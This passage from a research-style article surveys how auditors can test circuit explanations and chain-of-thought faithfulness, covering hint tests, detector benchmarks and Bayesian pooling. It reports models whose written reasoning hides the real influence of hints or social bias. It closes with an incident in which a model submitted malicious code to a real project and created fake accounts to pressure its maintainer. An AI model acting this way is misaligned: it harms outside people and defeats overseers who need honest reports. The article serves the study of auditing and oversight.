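| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.02 | 20 |

The circuit in the first row differs most from the full model but has the best score. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Extreme unfaithfulness usually occurred on prompts where the full model's response was close to zero, while the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where the response was large. On one subject-verb prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they added more edges. They conclude that extreme scores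 are mostly benign.

Division is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak response, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the minor edges contribute only slightly less. For example, the scores of a circuit's edges might total 0.80 on one prompt and 0.10 on another, while those of the remaining edges total 0.10 and 0.05. The circuit's share of the total then falls from 89% to 67%. The circuit describes the model's behavior on the second prompt somewhat less well, but not nearly as badly as an unfaithfulness of 20 suggests.

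A circuit can differ only slightly from the full model and still give a different answer. If the full model scores the correct answer 0.005 above the wrong one and the circuit scores it 0.005 below, the two margins differ by only 0.01, but the answers are opposite. Anyone who uses a circuit to explain one output should report the raw difference between the margins and whether the circuit gives the same answer, as well as the ratio.

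### When many circuits work

Even with better scores and enough data, an analyst might find several circuits that pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit, which rules out sampling error. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

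A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either case. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this one network that each reproduced its answers perfectly with everything else removed. On average, they found 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they searched for places in the network where each might be implemented and found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including matches for both algorithms. Each finding was true of the network, but they could not all be its one real mechanism.

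As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, but no network had exactly one interpretation. Preferring the smallest circuit did not resolve this ambiguity, and the paper questions whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

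The paper also considers whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model can use any circuit that serves that purpose. But the tests do not support an auditor's claim that one mechanism rather than another produced an answer, because they do not distinguish between the two. The experiments used toy networks, and nobody can check every circuit in a large language model, but the paper argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

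Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common tokens. But edges found only with rare tokens also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most frequency levels achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

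The different circuits here seem to be samples from one mechanism with many redundant paths. The tests could have detected separate mechanisms, because they did so in small models that the researchers had trained to use two different rules. They could have missed accuracy differences of less than about one to three percentage points, and differences within individual components.

Makou and colleagues also show that a lenient test can hide the problem. Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, not just those the method selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers who report that a circuit reproduces a model's answers should therefore specify which edges were active in the test.

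### Would two auditors file the same claim?

Under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Neither requirement mentions circuits, but a provider could offer a circuit as evidence. Mahale tested whether a second analyst with the same model and tool would reach the same conclusion.

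The study examined indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the replacement rule, the metric for judging a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the seed that selected them. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main experiment. These choices gave 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required standard. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program converted the circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves.

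The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements. If *N* specifications produce statements and *n*<sub>c</sub> of them produce statement *c*, it is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and spread over many components. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers and in few components. An auditor given both would have contradictory accounts of the same model.

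Agreeing on one choice in advance helped only a little:

| What both analysts hold fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| nothing | 73.2% |
| seed | 73.1% |
| wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| replacement rule | 70.1% |
| metric for judging circuits | 59.4% |
| circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

Fixing the seed only slightly reduces how often two analysts who use the same prompts disagree, because their other choices still differ. This small reduction does not show how often changing only the seed would alter one analyst's result.

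Circuit size accounts for much of the headline disagreement rate. When size is held fixed and the claim covers only whether the behaviour is mostly in the early, middle or late layers, analysts still disagree in 27.1% of pairs. Random circuits of the same sizes would produce disagreement in 38.2% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model.

Mahale considers the objection that these circuits may be interchangeable, like those of Makou and colleagues. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is close to what chance would produce. Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

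This reply is only partly convincing. About a third of the circuits had ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Circuits that cannot do the task are weak evidence about whether successful circuits share a mechanism. The largest circuits were right on 95% of prompts and agreed with one another on 92%. Kappa was still low at that size because it discounts the agreement expected when two circuits are both nearly always right. Makou and colleagues also found their circuits using one method with fixed settings, while Mahale deliberately varied the method, so both results can be correct.

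To decide whether a claim is reliable enough to submit, Mahale proposes a criterion called filability. The analyst lists every defensible specification, runs them all, and calculates the share π\* that supports the most common statement. The claim is filable at tolerance α if

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications must agree, but only 41.1% did. A simpler statement for people affected by a decision, with only two possible versions, also failed, with 72.9% agreement.

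Under this criterion, a regulator does not have to decide which specification is correct, but the result depends on what the provider includes in the list. A provider could raise π\* by adding many similar specifications that favour one statement, or by making the statement vaguer. Mahale also left out specifications that produced no circuit. Counting all 15,840 would have reduced support for the most common statement from 41.1% to 19.6%. The exclusions were uneven across the four metrics, since one lost almost none of its specifications and made up 52% of those that remained.

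The study covers one small model and one task, and the flip rate could be higher or lower for other models or tasks. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. The statements describe how the model performs the task in general, which suits the "general logic" item in Annex IV. A person who uses Article 86 to ask about one decision needs a claim about that decision. An exact patching result for that decision can be sound even if no statement about the whole task is filable.

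Agreement between analysts also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to the behaviour it supposedly explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were highly consistent, but disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as disabling the task's own circuit. These circuits consisted largely of components that many tasks share. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. An auditor who attributes an answer to a circuit can run the same check on that prompt by disabling an unrelated task's circuit and seeing whether the answer changes as much.

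## Checking verdicts on written reasoning against labelled cases

To measure how often a test of written reasoning is right, an auditor must try it on cases where the correct verdict is already known. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to provide such cases in *FaithCoT-Bench*. In their task, a detector receives one question and a model's chain of thought, and must decide whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. This is separate from whether the answer is correct, since a model that miscalculates and writes the miscalculation down has still reported its reasoning faithfully.

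Four language models answered 100 logic puzzles, 100 questions that invite common misconceptions, 100 algebra problems and 78 hard biology questions, which produced over 1,000 usable traces. Two experts labelled the traces in three rounds. They first worked separately, then discussed the cases they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded any cases they still could not settle. Their final agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across subjects. Two auditors working separately should expect lower agreement, because these values were measured after discussion and exclude the cases the experts could not settle.

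### Labels based on the text alone

Nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. They attributed about 42% of unfaithful traces to post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen, and about 58% to steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step.

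A skipped step is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model can carry out a simple step internally without writing it down, which leaves the trace incomplete but not false. In one labelled example, a model writes that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes, correctly, that the word did not originally stand for a phrase. The experts labelled this trace unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the Greek origin. Neither reading establishes whether the model used the Greek origin to choose its answer.

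Mistaking unfaithful reasoning for faithful reasoning is harder to notice than the opposite error. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a model that answers E to an algebra problem. When the prompt hints that the answer is B, the model writes a coherent derivation of B and never mentions the hint. Two experts could easily agree that this derivation is faithful and both be wrong. High agreement shows that the experts applied the same standard to the text, but that standard could be a poor guide to what happened inside the model.

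This doubt also affects the comparison of detectors. Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods. Two are simple baselines that guess randomly or measure how predictable the text is. Five change the reasoning or the order of the answer options and check whether the answer changes. Two track the model's probabilities, and two ask another language model to judge the trace. The main results are F1 scores, which combine the share of unfaithful traces that a method detects with the share of its flags that are correct.

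On Qwen2.5-7B's algebra traces, the two judges scored 72 and 73, and the method that inserts mistakes into the reasoning scored 59. The other six methods, excluding baselines, scored 21 to 39. About 26% of these traces were unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every trace would have scored 41.

The language-model judges did best in most of the comparisons, but the evaluation prompt published by Shen and colleagues defines unfaithfulness in nearly the same terms as the experts' instructions. A judge that agrees with the experts may just be good at applying the same rules to the same text.

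F1 scores also make it hard to compare models. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write misleading reasoning that is harder to detect, partly because the judges' F1 scores were often lower for those models. But F1 tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer, even if the detector is equally good. On the logic puzzles, the better judge had a lower F1 score for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama-3.1-8B (71 versus 78), yet its agreement with the experts was higher (kappa of 0.59 versus 0.46).

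### Right and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfaithful trace a higher score than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on how common unfaithful traces are. They also calculated it separately for traces with correct and wrong answers:

| Signal | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
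|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Removing steps changes the answer little | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Steps lack support in the earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge's results cover 1,303 traces and the others cover 633. The first row flags traces that end in a wrong answer, which requires the answer key, so it is not a usable detector. It still did at least as well as every automatic measure except the judge, because 69% of the unfaithful traces in the full set ended in a wrong answer, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful traces it flags and the share of faithful traces it passes, which here is the average of 69% and 71%, or 0.70. A detector could therefore look useful just by recognising wrong answers.

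That shortcut is unavailable among traces with wrong answers, where none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance. Their confidence intervals extend to about 0.6, so they may still be modestly better than chance. The judge still did better than chance, scoring 0.679, but pooling four models slightly inflated that figure. Within each model, it scored between 0.60 and 0.66. The judge was GPT-4o-mini with a single fixed prompt, so a stronger model might do better.

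The experts may have known which answers were correct, and a wrong answer can make the reasoning before it look worse. Angdembay and colleagues concede that this may partly explain why unfaithfulness is concentrated in wrong answers. The concentration also depends on the version of the data. In Shen and colleagues' published counts, only 52% of unfaithful traces had wrong answers, which would lower the AUROC in the first row to about 0.64. In the later release, the number of unfaithful traces with correct answers fell from 185 to 107, while the total number of labelled traces grew. At least 78 traces must therefore have been relabelled, removed or marked differently for correctness, which is a large change for labels with such high reported agreement.

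Angdembay and colleagues also found an error in the benchmark's documentation. Each trace has a code from 1 to 4 that combines faithfulness with correctness, and the documentation swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. They discovered this by comparing the codes with the stored answers and the answer key, and by checking which reading reproduced the published accuracy figures. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. Until then, anyone who relied on it would have concluded that most unfaithful reasoning accompanies correct answers and that the judge works best on wrong answers, when the reverse is true in both cases.

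### Why the step-removal measure points the wrong way

The step-removal measure deletes one step at a time and records how far the probability of the final answer *a* moves. For a trace with *T* steps, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|P(a\mid\text{all steps})-P(a\mid\text{all steps except }i)\bigr|$$

A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the written steps. On the benchmark, the average scores were:

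| Expert label | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| faithful | 0.230 | 0.371 |
| unfaithful | 0.405 | 0.397 |

Faithful traces with correct answers had the lowest average score, which is why the AUROC is below 0.5. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. This redundancy resembles that of the three adjectives in the film review. If the model could not have solved the problem, the text may be all that supports the answer, so deleting part of it does more damage. If they are right, the score measures how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is faithful.

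Question difficulty could produce the same pattern without any rationalisation. A model is less certain about hard questions, so deleting a step moves its probabilities more. Experts may also find more gaps in reasoning about hard questions. Shen and colleagues report that 38% of traces for hard logic puzzles were unfaithful, compared with 18% for easy ones. Comparing faithful and unfaithful traces for questions of equal difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

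Reversing the measure gives an AUROC of 0.651, but an auditor should hesitate to use it that way. A low score would then count in favour of a trace, even though a model that ignored its written reasoning would also get a low score.

### From a detector to a verdict

An auditor who flags a trace needs to know how likely it is that this trace is unfaithful. AUROC does not answer that question, because the answer also depends on how common unfaithful traces are. In the four-way labels, they make up 26% of the total. Suppose a detector flags 70% of unfaithful traces (its sensitivity) and passes 70% of faithful ones (its specificity). A detector whose scores follow bell curves could achieve this with an AUROC of about 0.77, close to the judge's. For 1,000 traces, the results would be:

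| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfaithful | 182 | 78 | 260 |
| faithful | 222 | 518 | 740 |

Only 182 of the 404 flagged traces are unfaithful, or 45%. In general, if π is the share of unfaithful traces,

$$P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

A flag raises the probability that a trace is unfaithful from 26% to 45%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 13%. Flags are therefore useful for deciding which traces to investigate, but an auditor who reported every flagged trace as unfaithful would be wrong more often than right. If only 5% of a system's traces were unfaithful, the same detector's flags would be correct 11% of the time. For flags to be correct 90% of the time on the benchmark, where 26% of traces are unfaithful, a detector with 70% sensitivity could wrongly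 flag at most about 2.7% of faithful traces.

The judge separates faithful from unfaithful traces better when the answer is correct, but its flags are less likely to be right in those cases. If its scores are bell-shaped and the cut-off makes sensitivity and specificity equal, its AUROC of 0.830 for correct answers corresponds to about 75% for each. Because 14% of these traces are unfaithful, about 32% of the flags would be right. For wrong answers, sensitivity and specificity would each be about 63%, but 45% of the traces are unfaithful, so about 58% of the flags would be right. An auditor therefore needs to know the judge's error rates and the share of unfaithful traces for the kind of case under review. The percentages here are calculated by taking the experts' labels as correct.

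### Labels made by inserting a hint

Researchers can introduce a known influence instead of relying on how the reasoning looks. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is B", and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. As in the test with inserted adjectives and adverbs, an explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the inserted text.

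Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model.

Deciding whether a trace acknowledges the hint still takes judgment. A model might write that the user suggests B, then claim to have reached B independently. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. When the hint was a user's opinion, one classifier, which combined keyword patterns with a panel of language models, rated 883 traces as faithful that a single language-model judge rated as unfaithful. Only two traces were rated the opposite way. Agreement between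 the two classifiers was barely above chance (kappa = 0.06). Changing the classifier also moved one model from first place to seventh.

A judge can agree with human annotators most of the time and still be a poor classifier. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge that agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time. But it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. If these figures come from the same annotated traces, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed 84% of the time.

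### Omitting a cause

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning needs additional verification before anyone relies on it as an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava, replying to an earlier version, object to treating the omission of a hint as proof that the reasoning is unfaithful, because a short text cannot list every influence on an answer. They do not claim that all reasoning is faithful.

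In experiments on small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. Replacing the reasoning in failed traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases, the written reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. The following probabilities for a single question are made up:

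| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| without the hint | written without the hint | 0.05 |
| with the hint | written without the hint | 0.15 |
| without the hint | written with the hint | 0.80 |

Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 0.10. Swapping in the new reasoning without the hint raises it by 0.75, so most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava averaged such differences over many questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the average effect through the reasoning was positive for every small model and task they tested.

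An auditor could make the same comparison for one logged case if the model can be rerun. Because the texts are fixed, each probability takes one forward pass and no sampling. A result like the one in the table would refute the claim that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The trace would still not be a full explanation, because a reader could not learn from it why the reasoning favoured that answer.

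Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion and *k* = 16, this chance reached almost 90% for one model. They interpret the steady rise as a sign that the model's reasoning is incomplete rather than only occasionally faithful. But the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as *k* grows, whatever the cause. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its runs would reach 89% at *k* = 16. The researchers accept that the measure cannot decide individual cases, and a mention in one trace does not make another trace faithful if that trace omits the hint.

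The hint test also ignores cases where the hint had no effect, so a model that mentioned every hint would always pass. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, count mentions of both influential and uninfluential insertions, then calculate the correlation between influence and mention across a whole dataset. They describe the result for a single pair of runs as a noisy signal, which is good enough for training a model but not for a verdict.

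### When one changed answer is weak evidence

Angdembay and colleagues built their own hint cases from mathematics problems. They sampled one answer to each problem without a hint, and if it was wrong, they asked again with a hint towards the correct one. They kept the traces that switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint, which gave 185 cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 70 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

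Llama solved 59% of the same questions when asked again without a hint. Only 25% of Llama's questions and 29% of Qwen's got wrong answers in both of two further attempts. Many of the original changes from wrong to right could therefore have happened without the hint. Even if the hint had made the correct answer certain, it would have been necessary in only about 41% of Llama's cases.

More runs with and without the hint would show how much the hint changes the rate of the answer. They would not fully establish whether the logged answer depended on the hint, for the same reason that rates of 70% and 40% left a wide range for the probability of necessity. Macar and colleagues' method of resampling from individual sentences also estimates rates. An auditor should not call the reasoning unfaithful on the basis of only one changed answer.

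Young avoided this problem by having the models always choose the most probable token. An unhinted rerun should then give the same answer, so a change can be attributed to the added text. The change might still have little to do with the hint's content, because any extra sentence could redirect the reasoning. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead would show how often unrelated text changes the answer.

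The step-removal measure also did worse than chance on Angdembay and colleagues' hint cases, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the faithful traces came from problems the model had solved without help and the unfaithful ones from problems it had just failed. The two groups therefore differ in difficulty as well as in the use of a hint.

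The same cases offer a limited test of whether the experts' labels correspond to anything inside a model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise the hint cases, then applied them to the expert-labelled traces with wrong answers. The average AUROC across layers was 0.616 for Llama, significantly above chance, and 0.484 for Qwen. A classifier that read only the text did not transfer, so Llama's result probably reflects more than obvious features of the wording. But the overlap is small, and the activations came from feeding the finished traces back into the model, not from the original runs.

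Probes did worse when trained on another kind of artificial case, in which the researchers told models to write a justification for a given answer. Probes could recognise these traces in all seven models tested, but such a probe averaged 0.431 on Llama's expert-labelled traces with wrong answers. A detector's success on instructed rationalisations is therefore poor evidence that it will recognise unfaithful reasoning that models produce without being told to.

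### Explanations that contradict an edited model

Researchers can also control the reason for an answer by changing what a model takes to be true. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) did this mainly by putting false facts in the prompt. For example, one version of a model is told that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

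The test covered seven measures, two models and four tasks. A measure succeeds on a pair of explanations if it scores the faithful one higher than the unfaithful one, so random scores would succeed half the time. No measure did significantly better than chance on all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable one, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is paraphrased, succeeded more than 50% of the time on all eight, but significantly so on only five. The measure that replaces the reasoning with dots succeeded on 82% of fact-checking pairs with Qwen-2.5-7B but only 28% with Gemma-2-9B. A measure's performance on one model is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

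The success rate fell from 82% to 0.8% when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, instead of how far its probability moved. Most of this drop probably comes from ties, which count as failures, because a yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same verdict. The comparison with 50% is therefore unfair to yes-or-no measures, but an auditor still can't use them to tell tied explanations apart.

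The constructed ground truth also has weaknesses. The main tests used explanations written to fit each false fact rather than reasoning the models produced. The edits also did not always work. The researchers checked whether edited models assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. On a task about analogies between capital cities, they did so less than half the time, so some of the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful.

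Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) avoid editing the model. They designed tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place, according to Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Angdembay and colleagues report that several measures based on altering the reasoning scored below chance in this test as well, so the failure is not limited to labels that experts assign by reading. Sun cautions that this kind of ground truth is tied to the tasks used to produce it. An auditor would need test cases built from payment decisions before relying on a detector to judge the reasoning of a system that approves payments.

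## Deciding how strong a claim to report

If fewer than half of a detector's flags are right, an auditor cannot use a flag to declare one trace unfaithful. The auditor can still report something weaker, such as how often flags of this kind are right. In general, an analyst can choose among five kinds of conclusion:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one output | A rerun with a stated edit and either no random draws or the original random numbers; failing that, bounds that lie clearly on one side of the cut-off | "Deleting 'gorgeous' leaves the label of this review positive." |
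| Estimate with an interval | Enough runs on this input to calculate a margin of error | "On this question, the hint raises the rate of answer A by 30 points, plus or minus 13." |
| Claim about similar cases | Results from a defined group of cases that includes this one | "Among cases like this one, about 45% of flagged traces are unfaithful." |
| Population-level claim | A representative sample of inputs | "The model's explanations omit an influential insertion 15% of the time." |
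| No claim | A reason why the available evidence cannot settle the matter | "The two words always appear together in the log, so the effect of 'gorgeous' alone is unknown." |

Conclusions lower in the table can be harder to support than those above them. The verdict in the first row takes two forward passes, while the population-level claim may take thousands of runs. The conclusions are also not interchangeable, so an analyst who reports an average because the evidence does not support a verdict should say so.

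Some conditions apply to every row. The evidence has to match the claim's level on the causal ladder, as Joshi and colleagues require. An analyst who tested many words has to control the false discovery rate or apply a stricter correction. If defensible choices of method lead to different statements, the claim fails Mahale's filability test.

Reporting no claim is most useful when the analyst also says what would settle the question. For the logged run with a hint, an auditor can report that the probability of necessity is between 0.43 and 0.86, and add that the operator's saved random numbers would narrow this range to a yes or no.

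### Partial pooling

An analyst with few runs on one input often has many runs on similar inputs. Partial pooling combines the two by moving the estimate for that input towards the average for the similar inputs. It moves the estimate further when the input's own data are noisy or the similar inputs closely resemble one another.

In the hint example, 20 runs per condition gave an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15. Suppose the analyst has also tried the same kind of hint on many other questions, where its effect averages 0.05 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. If *x* is the question's own estimate, *s* its standard error, μ the average and τ the spread between questions, then

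$$\text{pooled estimate}=\frac{x/s^2+\mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2+1/\tau^2},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s^2+1/\tau^2}}$$

The question's own estimate, 0.30, gets a weight of 1/0.15², or 44, and the average, 0.05, gets a weight of 1/0.10², or 100. The pooled estimate is (44 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.05)/144, or about 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% interval is 0.01 to 0.59 without pooling and −0.04 to 0.29 with it. Because the pooled interval includes zero, an analyst would report that the hint had an effect only if they looked at this question alone.

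Pooling can mislead if this question is unusual. If the hint's true effect here is 0.30, the pooled estimate will average 0.13 over repeated experiments of this size, and its 95% interval will contain the true value only about 41% of the time. A person affected by an unusual decision could fairly complain that the analyst had explained it with other people's data.

Most results that look unusual are ordinary cases with lucky draws. If the true effects follow a bell curve, only about 2% of questions with an estimate of 0.30 have a true effect that large. Pooling reduces the typical error across all questions from 0.15 to 0.08. With more runs, the other questions have less influence on the pooled estimate. If a question's own estimate stays at 0.30, its pooled estimate is 0.22 with 100 runs per condition and 0.28 with 700.

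This reply assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the hint has an effect of 0.03 on 95% of questions and 0.49 on the other 5%, which gives nearly the same average and spread. A question with an estimate of 0.30 then has about an 11% chance of belonging to the small group, and the pooled estimate of 0.13 is wrong for every question. An analyst should therefore check how the effects are distributed before pooling, report the estimate both with and without it, and use any remaining budget for more runs of the case at hand. Pooling changes nothing when the effect is measured exactly. The effect of deleting "gorgeous" has a standard error of zero, so the pooled estimate would give all the weight to the result for that review.

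### Faithfulness for a single question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used partial pooling to judge the explanations that language models give for their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

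Their definition of faithfulness compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' genders. The first is the concept's effect on the answers. Another language model rewrites the question with the concept changed or removed, and the researchers measure the KL divergence between the answers before and after, averaged over the rewrites. The second number is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. The faithfulness of the explanations for question *x* is the correlation between the two across the question's concepts:

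$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\text{corr}\bigl(\text{effect on answers},\ \text{rate of mention}\bigr)$$

A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. The score describes the full set of answers a model might give to one question, so it does not show whether a particular explanation was faithful.

The researchers use a hierarchical Bayesian model that pools information in two stages. The first stage estimates the concepts' effects, assuming that concepts of the same type, such as social identity, have effects of similar size. The effects can differ in direction, because gender might favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another. The second stage estimates the correlations, assuming that those for individual questions vary around a common average. Without this pooling, the correlations would be very unstable because most questions contain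 fewer than ten concepts.

They tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to reveal social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The average scores, with 90% intervals, were:

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
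| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that the oldest model gave the most faithful explanations, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is tentative. The order stayed the same when they averaged over many resampled sets of questions, but such averages tend to reproduce the order in the original 30 questions.

Scores for single questions are even less certain. One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the results were:

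| Concept | Effect on answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| what each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| the event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these two columns is −0.50. The published score is −0.34, which is closer to GPT-4o's average, as expected from pooling. The score's 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so an analyst could not tell from the score alone whether the correlation is negative.

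The score can also be high for a misleading explanation, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. In a question about two office workers, GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the workers were doing. The score was 0.80, even though that concept had an effect of only 0.03 and the other two had effects of 0.02 and 0.03.

More specific statements have better support. In a question about who acted calmly at a party, Claude chose the person who was talking softly in 26% of its answers. When the genders were removed, it chose that person in 84%. With 50 answers to each version, the margin of error on this 58-point difference is about 16 points. In its explanations, Claude cited the lack of information and never mentioned gender. An analyst can report these findings about the question with some confidence, without using the faithfulness score or data from other questions.

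Matton and colleagues found two patterns of this kind in many BBQ questions. Some explanations hid social bias, and others hid what the researchers interpret as an effect of safety training, in which the model declines to choose because the question mentions someone's identity but gives ambiguity as the reason. In one MedQA case, Claude never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although it had the largest effect of any concept.

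The rewritten questions limit how strong a claim these findings can support. In one case, the model that wrote them was supposed to change only the characters' races but changed their genders too. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?* adds that the method can underestimate the effect of a concept that is closely correlated with another. Removing one of the two concepts leaves the model with much of the same information, as with the three adjectives in the film review.

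### Replaying an incident

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, raised the same problem with higher stakes. The institute was testing AI models' hacking skills on a simulated network, and the models also had access to the real internet. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

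During the run, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. It may have attacked them because it lacked evidence that they were real. That explanation is an instance-level claim about a long run with many random draws, and nobody can repeat the run exactly.

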